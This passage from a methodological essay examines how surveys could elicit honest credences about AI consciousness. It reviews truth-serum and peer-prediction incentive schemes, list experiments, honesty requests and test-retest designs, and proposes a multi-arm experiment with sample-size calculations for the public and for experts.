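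Prelec's proof assumes that all respondents start with the same prior, or initial estimate of how opinion is divided, and change it only in response to their own view. It also assumes that the sample is large enough that no single answer affects the totals, and that each respondent expects the others to be honest.

There is good evidence that people's own views affect their estimates of other people's. In a 1977 experiment, Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who were willing expected more of the other students to be willing than those who refused did. But Weaver and Prelec doubt that anyone has a prior unaffected by their own opinion, and they note that people with the same opinion often make quite different predictions. Lehmann finds the same in published datasets.

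Opposed identities don't automatically break the scheme. If boosters and scoffers each overestimate the size of their own group, each side has even more reason to think its own answer will be surprisingly common. But the scheme can fail for people who privately disagree with their own side.

Suppose a woman thinks that current AI is conscious but works among scoffers, so she expects only 3% of respondents to say "yes". She also knows that boosters will predict a much higher figure, and she guesses that the average prediction will be 10%. She therefore expects "yes" to score log(0.03/0.10) = −1.20 and "no" to score log(0.97/0.90) = 0.07, which gives her a financial reason to agree with her colleagues. Researchers most want to make answers like hers honest, but the assumption of a common prior rules out people like her. Under that assumption, her own "yes" would have made her expect more "yes"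 answers than her colleagues do.

Credences are also difficult to score because the scheme needs a fixed set of answers, so a survey would have to sort percentages into bands, such as 0%, 1% to 5%, and 6% to 20%. With only 67 specialists, as in the survey by Caviola and Saad, some bands would contain a handful of people. Lehmann describes a study by Zhou and colleagues in which experts chose among seven bands to forecast energy prices. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, earned high scores, but those who predicted something in between got a negative score. On a survey about AI consciousness, an expert who honestly gave a probability of 10% could lose money because her colleagues had clustered at 1% and 30%.

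### Does the truth serum make people more honest?

Weaver and Prelec tested the scheme with a question whose answers they could check. They showed people names and terms from fields such as history, science and literature, and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was exaggerating, careless or mistaken. In some groups, people earned extra money for every item they claimed to recognise.

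In the first experiment, with 133 people, the third with the highest truth-serum scores each won $25. In the control group, chance decided who won. The second experiment had 117 people and paid them according to their score on each item. The share of invented items that people claimed to recognise was:

| Experiment and extra payment | Control group | Truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| First, no extra payment | 20% | 14% |
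| First, 10 cents per item recognised | 42% | 14% |
| Second, no extra payment | 24% | 13% |
| Second, 25 cents per item recognised | 55% | 16% |

These are large effects, especially where people had a reason to exaggerate. But people in the first experiment also read that an MIT professor had invented a method that rewarded honesty and had published it in *Science*. They may have become more honest because they believed this, regardless of how the formula worked. Lehmann calls this approach the "intimidation method" and argues that most tests of the truth serum measure the effect of telling people that honesty is rewarded.

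In a third experiment, Weaver and Prelec left out the explanation and told 27 people only that their payments would depend on their own answers and those of earlier respondents. After each item, the participants saw what they had earned. They claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, more than the 13% in the comparable group that had received an explanation. They claimed to recognise fewer as the survey went on, which suggests that they were learning from the payments. Respondents could not learn this way from a single question about AI consciousness.

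Other tests have had mixed results. Barrage and Lee asked students to vote on donating money to a public good, and 81% were in favour when the vote was hypothetical, but only 40% when real money was at stake. Telling students about the truth serum reduced the hypothetical figure to 66%, which closed a little over a third of the gap and was no better than warning them that people tend to exaggerate. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reports that the truth-serum instructions removed the exaggeration for only one of the goods tested. The instructions also worked only on women and on people with little experience of such studies, so Lehmann suggests that they might fail with a panel of experienced men. One study of students is weak evidence for this, but many AI researchers would fit that description.

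Baillon and colleagues found that the truth serum made no difference to answers about people's own health, well-being and language knowledge. Perhaps most people had answered honestly anyway. When the researchers preselected an answer, people paid under the truth serum were slightly less likely to keep it, so the scheme may have made them more careful.

The closest tests to a question about AI consciousness used philosophical questions. Schoenegger told some people that a truth-serum payment would reward honesty, and their answers differed from other people's on four of seven questions. He and Verheyen found no effect in a follow-up with different questions. Even the first result is hard to interpret, because nobody knows which set of answers was more honest.

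Experts can respond to such promises too. John and colleagues asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices, and told some of them that the truth serum would reward honest answers with donations to charity. Those psychologists admitted to slightly more. But John and colleagues also asked how many people would conceal what they had done. The truth serum guarantees honesty only if everyone expects everyone else to be honest, and this question gave respondents a reason to doubt that.

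Researchers also create an ethical problem when they assure respondents that honesty will earn them the most money, because they can't guarantee this. Lehmann warns that people may learn to distrust such promises, and he doesn't yet recommend any of the schemes he reviews for practical use.

### Paying people to match one another

A simpler approach is to pay people when their answers agree. In an early example, two strangers saw the same picture and earned points for labelling it with the same word. But Lehmann points out that someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because her partner probably won't know which kind it is. Similarly, a neuroscientist with an unusual but good argument that some AI is conscious would earn more by ignoring the argument.

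Miller and colleagues proposed peer prediction in 2005 as a way to fix this. The method uses each respondent's answer to estimate how likely another respondent is to give each possible answer, and pays the first respondent according to how accurate that estimate turns out to be. If a referee's honest opinion of a paper is evidence of what the next referee will think, the referee can earn more by reporting it honestly. However, the organiser has to know in advance how opinions are likely to be distributed, and respondents can earn at least as much by all agreeing to give the same answer.

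Gao and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk play a simple version of this game over many rounds. The players soon settled on dishonest answers that paid better, while people who received a fixed payment were more truthful. The game favoured the fixed payment because coordination was unusually easy and telling the truth took no effort. People who answer a survey once can't learn from each other this way, but they may not need to if they all know which answer most people expect.

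*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version for skilled forecasters. The organiser divides them into separate groups and pays each forecaster for how close she comes to the median forecast of another group. If she expects that group to look for the truth, her best strategy is to look for it too. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends this method for questions about threats to humanity's survival, where the answer may come too late for anyone to be paid.

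To test it, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month. One group competed for prizes of $100 based on the actual outcomes. A second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Winners in the third group were drawn at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

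This is encouraging, but the participants were trying to match proven experts on questions with real answers. As Lehmann notes, they may have treated the panel's forecasts as nearly the same as the truth. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 sets of COVID-19 policies would affect deaths. The teams gave similar answers, but no one could check them against the true effects.

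Karger and colleagues list four ways the method could go wrong. Forecasters might expect the other group to be biased, leave out information that the other group lacks, make little effort, or collude. For missing information, they suggest large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. For bias, they suggest recruiting forecasters with strong records, who have no reason to expect bias in one another, but nobody has a record of correctly judging whether machines are conscious.

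The effect of expected bias follows from a slightly simplified version of their model. Let p be a respondent's own credence, m the median she expects from the other group, a how much she cares about stating her own view accurately, and b the size of the payment for matching. Her best report is

r = (a·p + b·m)/(a + b)

In the original model, everyone's evidence is equally good and unbiased, so she expects the others to agree with her, and p equals m. Now suppose that her own credence, p, is 10% but the median she expects, m, is 2%. If a and b are both 1, she reports 6%. If b rises to 4, she reports 3.6%. A larger payment therefore moves her report away from her credence, whereas with an ordinary scoring rule it would have moved her report towards it.

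That effect could be large. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the AI researchers who gave probabilities had a median of 25% for 2034 but typically guessed that the median would be 50%. A researcher with those two numbers would report 37.5% if a and b were equal, and 45% if b were four times a. If many researchers did this, the published median would be far above what they privately thought. The next group surveyed might then take that figure as the best guide to what others would say, and repeat it.

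Prediction markets can have the same circularity. Ordinarily, traders buy and sell a contract that pays out if an event occurs. In a self-resolving market, the contract pays its own closing price, so no event is needed. Ahlstrom-Vij had people trade on the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But many of the traders failed a test on the rules, so they may have traded as if the payout depended on the urn's contents. They had also seen balls drawn from the urn, which gave them a reason to expect the price to approach the true share. Traders in a market on AI consciousness would have nothing similar to observe, and the price could stay at 20% for years just because they all expected it to.

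## Survey designs that could separate the explanations

Researchers can look for insincere answers with several methods that require neither paying respondents nor knowing the correct answer. Each method targets a different reason for a misleading answer, so using several could show which reasons matter. Studies of AI consciousness have barely begun to do this. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) lists ten attitudes that could lie behind the same sentence about a chatbot, from strategic pretence to delusion, and notes that existing studies rely entirely on self-reports.

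### Asking people to be honest

The simplest method is to ask a randomly chosen group to answer honestly and compare its answers with everyone else's. A slightly stronger version has people tick a box to promise that they will. Both methods target knowing misreports, since people who believe their answers have no reason to change them.

Graham and Yair's survey about the 2020 election asked one group to ignore their feelings about the people and events in the question and say what they believed to be true. A second group got the same request and also read that people sometimes say something good or bad about someone by choosing an answer they don't believe, which hinted that researchers might notice such answers. Neither message had a detectable effect on Republicans. But such requests typically narrow party gaps by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Even with 1,737 Republicans, the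 standard error was 1.9 points, so the survey would probably have missed an effect of the usual size.

A request for honesty may also make people think harder, which would reduce congenial inference too. A survey about AI consciousness could therefore test two requests on separate groups:

- Honesty: "Some people give the number their friends would approve of. Please give your own, even if your friends would laugh at it."
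- Care: "Before you answer, please think of at least one reason on each side."

If only the first request changes people's answers, misreporting is the more likely explanation. If only the second does, people were probably reasoning one-sidedly or guessing in haste. The test is imperfect because someone who has just thought of good reasons for doubt may feel worse about writing 0%.

The best wording also depends on whom people are trying to please. Peters separates conformist affirmation, giving the answer the situation seems to call for, from allegiance affirmation, supporting a group such as an online forum for users of a companion app. Mentioning friends addresses allegiance affirmation. For conformists, it might help more to say that experts disagree and that the researchers aren't hoping for any particular answer.

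### Hiding the answer in a list

In a list experiment, people say only how many statements they agree with. Graham and Yair showed one group four statements about the election, including "I voted in the election" and "I did not know where to vote". Another group saw the same four plus the claim that Joe Biden had won only because of fraud. The first group agreed with 1.173 statements on average and the second with 1.455. The difference of 0.282 implies that about 28% of the whole sample accepted the fraud claim, although nobody had to say so directly.

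Anyone who agrees with every statement, or with none, reveals their answer to each one. Graham and Yair therefore chose statements that few people would accept together.

The list method targets false answers that people give because they worry about what others will think, not those they privately enjoy giving. It also needs very large samples. Even with 2,064 Republicans in the survey, the difference between their list estimate and their direct answers had a standard error of 5 points.

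For AI consciousness, researchers could add the statement "There is at least a 5% chance that some AI system in use today has subjective experience." A respondent who privately thinks the chance is 10% but reports 0% would accept this in secret, though she might deny it in front of others. She would reject "Some AI system in use today is conscious" even in secret, so adding that statement instead would not reveal her misreport. The rest of the list could include "I used a chatbot last week" and "I have never used a chatbot", since nobody can truthfully accept both.

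### Letting people say something else first

A diner who enjoyed her meal but had rude waiters may give the food a bad rating if the survey asks only about the food. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) uses this example to explain response substitution, which David Gal and Derek Rucker tested in three experiments. In one, people read about Anne, who had bought a $250 fondue set and used it once. Those who had not yet had a chance to call her wasteful rated her as less intelligent than those who had.

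To reduce expressive answers, a survey can ask the question people want to answer before the one the researcher cares about. Yair and Huber (2021), in *How Robust Is Evidence of Partisan Perceptual Bias in Survey Responses?*, applied this method to ratings of physical attractiveness, which tend to be lower for members of the other party. The gap shrank substantially when people could express their partisan feelings through other questions. This is a useful precedent for surveys about AI consciousness because respondents can't look up the right answer in either case.

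Before asking about AI consciousness, researchers could ask, "How much do you trust the companies that make AI?" and "How sensible are people who say that chatbots are conscious?" A critic who would have written 0% to avoid helping OpenAI's marketing could then criticise the company directly. If critics give a higher average answer to the consciousness question than they do without these opening questions, some of the zeros were probably meant as criticism of the company.

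But the researcher has to guess which feeling people want to express. The two opening questions that Graham and Yair tried hardly changed Republicans' answers about election fraud. Either those answers were sincere or the opening questions didn't let people express the feeling behind them. Opening questions can also bring new considerations to mind, or show people that the main question is narrower than they thought.

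Gal and Rucker's third experiment suggests a way around some of these problems. They told some people in advance that they could add comments at the end, and this also reduced response substitution. With an open comment box at the end of a survey about AI, researchers would not have to mention any company or guess what people want to say.

Some questions make it easy for respondents to answer a different question from the one asked. Graham and Coppock (2021) discuss a poll of 575 Alabama voters in which 29% said that allegations against the politician Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. They argue that questions like this exaggerate how much news changes people's minds. "Has using ChatGPT made you more likely to think AI is conscious?" would have the same flaw, since an enthusiast could say yes just to praise ChatGPT.

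Gal also wondered whether people might come to believe what they say. If so, a respondent who writes 0% to please her friends could eventually believe that answer. A survey could detect the difference between her answer and her belief only if it reached her before then.

### Letting people say they don't know

Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, examined how ordinary polls encourage guessing. They cite an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% offered an explicit "don't know" or "not sure" option. In 2017 they asked people on Mechanical Turk nine factual questions, randomly varying the format. In the version most like a commercial poll, people were 35 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer when it suited their party. With a "don't know" option and an introduction saying it was fine not to know, the gap was 21 points. The researchers made both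 changes together, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

Shen and colleagues also tried confidence scoring. People rated each claim from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true), and only the extreme rating on the correct side counted as knowledge. This cut the gap from 22 points to about 10. They conclude that most of the excess comes from guesses by people who don't know the answer rather than from people who know it and misreport.

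Their second study is less encouraging. On one question about health insurance, 27% of people whose party was favored by the correct answer chose it, compared with 18% of the others. Confidence scoring reduced these figures to 2% and 0%. The gap had to shrink because almost nobody still counted as knowing the answer. When all four questions were combined, the gap didn't shrink.

Researchers can't score credences about AI consciousness as right or wrong, but they can compare confident people with unsure ones. If the gap between two groups comes mainly from members who say they have no real idea, guesses are producing it. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and the public how confident they were in their forecasts, and both gave a median of just over 50%, which the scale labelled "somewhat confident". A more concrete question would be, "If we asked you again next month, how different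 might your number be?" One weakness is that someone who misreports out of loyalty can also claim to be sure.

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues found that reminding people which party controlled part of Congress changed the gap on unemployment by about 16 points, depending on the party named. Naming AI companies in a question could likewise affect the answers, even in questions meant to let people express their feelings first.

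### Asking again weeks later

If someone writes 0% in March and 30% in April, and nothing relevant happened in between, the first answer was probably a guess. Graham used this idea to test people who claimed to be certain about political and scientific facts. When asked again, those who had been 100% certain of a right answer gave it an average probability of about 0.95, compared with about 0.75 for those who had been 100% certain of a wrong answer.

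Asking people the same question in two surveys can reveal guesses that confidence ratings alone would miss. One Republican was 87% sure that Barack Obama had never released his birth certificate, reasoning that otherwise there would have been no controversy. In the second survey, he was 75% sure that Obama had released it. On a question about foreign aid, people repeated a wrong answer about half the time, however sure they had said they were.

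Asking people the same question again identifies guesses much better than it identifies insincerity. Someone who answers 0% out of loyalty can easily remember and repeat that answer, so a misreport can look as stable as a settled belief. Graham checked for this by measuring some beliefs a second time with payments for correct answers, which isn't possible for questions about AI consciousness. A new AI model might also give people a good reason to change their minds between surveys, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a guess.

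Without a correct answer, researchers need another standard for how much answers normally change. They could ask the same people for the probability that there is life on other planets. If answers about AI are much less stable, uncertainty about how to use a percentage scale probably isn't the whole reason. They could also teach people to use the scale, as Graham did. Respondents read four short stories about someone estimating the price of petrol and judged how certain that person should be. The exercise took 60 to 90 seconds and made wrong answers about 40% more stable.

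### A proposed experiment

The following experiment, which combines these methods, is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run one like it.

In a recruitment survey about many topics, people say whether their friends would mostly laugh at the idea of conscious AI or mostly take it seriously. Their answers sort them into two groups before they know what the study is about. Two weeks later, they read a brief definition of subjective experience and give the probability that at least one AI system in use today has it. A random half also see a button marked "I have no real idea". Everyone who gives a number says how much it might change in a month.

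Four weeks after that, they answer again in one of five randomly chosen versions:

1. The same question with nothing added.
2. The honesty request first.
3. The request to think of reasons on both sides first.
4. Questions about AI companies, and about people who think AI is conscious, first.
5. A longer explanation of subjective experience first, with examples and a short test of understanding.

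A separate sample takes part in the list experiment, because it produces no individual percentages.

The table shows what each explanation for an answer predicts. "Moves" means the answer shifts away from the one the person's friends would favour or, in the last column, shifts in either direction.

| Treatment | Settled belief | Guess on the spot | Knowing misreport | Congenial inference | Different meaning of "conscious" |
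|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty request | Same | Varies | Moves | Same, unless it prompts more thought | Same |
| Reasons on both sides | Same | Varies | Same, unless it makes lying uncomfortable | Moves | Same |
| List experiment | Same | Varies | Moves if the person fears disapproval | Same | Same |
| Other opinions first | Same | Varies | Moves if they are what the person wanted to express | Same, unless new reasons come to mind | Same |
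| "No idea" button and confidence | Gives a number, sure | Presses it, or is unsure | Gives a number, claims to be sure | Gives a number, may feel sure | Gives a number, sure |
| Longer explanation | Same | Varies | Same | Same | Moves |
| Same question four weeks later | Same | Varies | Same | Varies, but stays on the friends' side | Same |

The experiment could not distinguish some pairs of explanations. A misreporter who enjoys her answer enough to ignore every request would respond the same way as someone with a settled belief. So would a person whose one-sided reasoning is so habitual that he can't think of a reason on the other side. Either request could also affect both knowing misreports and congenial inferences, so the experiment separates those two only if the honesty request mainly makes people honest and the other request mainly makes them think.

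It is hard to tell whether one person is guessing or reasoning towards their friends' view, but easier with a group. Among 100 respondents whose friends scoff at the idea of AI consciousness, second answers should scatter in both directions if the respondents are guessing, but most should stay low if they are reasoning towards their friends' view. Even then, researchers could estimate how common each process is, but not identify which respondents misreported.

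### How many people it would take

The usual test asks whether a treatment narrows the gap between two groups. It needs four cells, because each group has treated and untreated members. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, n the number of people in each cell, and δ the shrinkage in the gap that the researcher wants to detect. Chance errors in all four averages add up, so the standard error of the shrinkage is 2σ/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% significance test, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

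n = (2.8 × 2σ/δ)²

The forecasts collected by Dreksler and colleagues had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.36, depending on the group and the date, so 0.3 is a reasonable value for σ. In the political studies, treatments shrank the gap by 0.047 on average. Detecting a reduction of that size requires (1.68/0.047)², or about 1,280, people per cell. The proposed experiment's five versions make ten cells, so it would need about 12,800 people.

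That would be expensive but possible. But the parties started about 0.19 apart in the political studies, and groups may differ much less on AI consciousness. If the gap is 0.06 and a quarter of it is expressive, δ is 0.015 and the experiment needs about 12,500 people per cell, or 50,000 to test a single treatment. AI researchers and the public were even closer in their average answers about AI in 2024, at 12.5% and 16.3%.

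When gaps are this small, the method is poor at detecting expressive answers. A survey of 2,000 people, with 500 in each cell, can reliably detect only a shrinkage of 0.075 or more. Even if the whole 0.06 gap were expressive and the treatment removed all of it, the survey would have only about a 60% chance of detecting the change. If a quarter of the gap were expressive, the chance would be below 10%. A null result from a survey of that size would therefore be very weak evidence that the answers were sincere.

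A larger sample doesn't help if both groups shift their answers in the same direction. Suppose people whose friends laugh at the idea of conscious AI privately average 14%, and people whose friends take it seriously average 20%. Both groups are afraid of seeming gullible and report 6 points less, so the survey records 8% and 14%. An honesty request that worked perfectly would raise both averages by 6 points and leave the gap unchanged.

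Researchers should therefore also compare all treated people with all untreated people. This comparison needs a quarter as many people to detect an effect of the same size, so about 3,100 per cell could detect a shift of 0.015 shared across groups. It would also detect misreporting unrelated to group loyalty.

The first-wave answers also make estimates more precise, because researchers can subtract much of the variation that existed before the treatment. Graham and Yair asked the same question about fraud in two of their experiments. Estimates from 929 Republicans who had each given an earlier answer were about as precise as estimates from 1,737 who had not. If first and second answers about AI correlate at 0.7, the number of people needed per cell falls from 12,500 to about 6,400.

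Some misreports are easier to detect in the share of respondents who answer 0% than in the average answer. Suppose 25% of respondents write exactly 0%, but a fifth of them think 10% and would write that if asked to answer honestly. The request would raise the average by only half a percentage point, and detecting that change would take about 56,000 people in each of two groups, one that gets the request and one that doesn't. The share of zeros would fall from 25% to 20%, which about 1,100 people in each group could be enough to detect.

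### Adapting the design to experts

No survey of experts can reach these sample sizes. If all 582 AI researchers who answered Dreksler and colleagues' survey had been split equally among the four cells of one experiment, it could have reliably detected only a shrinkage of about 14 percentage points or more.

Comparing each expert's anonymous credence with her signed one is far more efficient. The two requests should come several weeks apart, with chance deciding which comes first. Let s be the standard deviation of the individual changes. The number of experts needed to detect an average change of δ is then

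n = (2.8 × s/δ)²

If s is 0.10, which is only a guess, 87 experts are enough to detect an average change of 3 points. With 67 experts, the number in Caviola and Saad's survey, the smallest detectable change is about 3.4 points.

Averaging the raw changes between anonymous and signed answers could hide the effect. A defender of biological theories might give a lower number when she signs her answer than when she is anonymous, while a defender of information-processing theories gives a higher one. Researchers should record each expert's theoretical position at the start and count a change as positive if it moves towards the answer that fits that position.

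Experts should also agree to sign one of their two answers before they give either. Otherwise, those with the most embarrassing credences could drop out when they learn that their names will appear. The other answer is harder to keep anonymous in a small field, where an age, a country and a favourite theory may identify someone. Researchers could collect few personal details and match the two answers with a code that each expert invents.

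The other adaptation is to ask for reasons before numbers. The expert first gives the strongest reason for her own view and the strongest reason against it. She then estimates how likely it is that only living things can be conscious and, if non-living things can be too, how likely it is that some current AI system is conscious. She gives her overall credence last. As in the earlier example, a neuroscientist who answers 60% and 25% has implied an overall credence of 10%. If she then writes 0%, the researcher can ask her about the difference.

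A respondent might say that she is 60% confident in a theory that rules out AI consciousness, that an AI system has a 25% chance of being conscious if the theory is wrong, and that its overall chance is 0%. Her first two answers imply an overall chance of 10%. She may be misreporting, or she may have forgotten to allow for the chance that her theory is wrong. The researchers could show her the calculation privately and let her revise any of the three numbers. If she immediately changes the 0% to 10%, an oversight is more likely, though a misreporter might do the same when shown the contradiction. If she keeps the 0% and raises her confidence in the theory to 100%, her answers become consistent, but the researchers still won't know whether she believes them.
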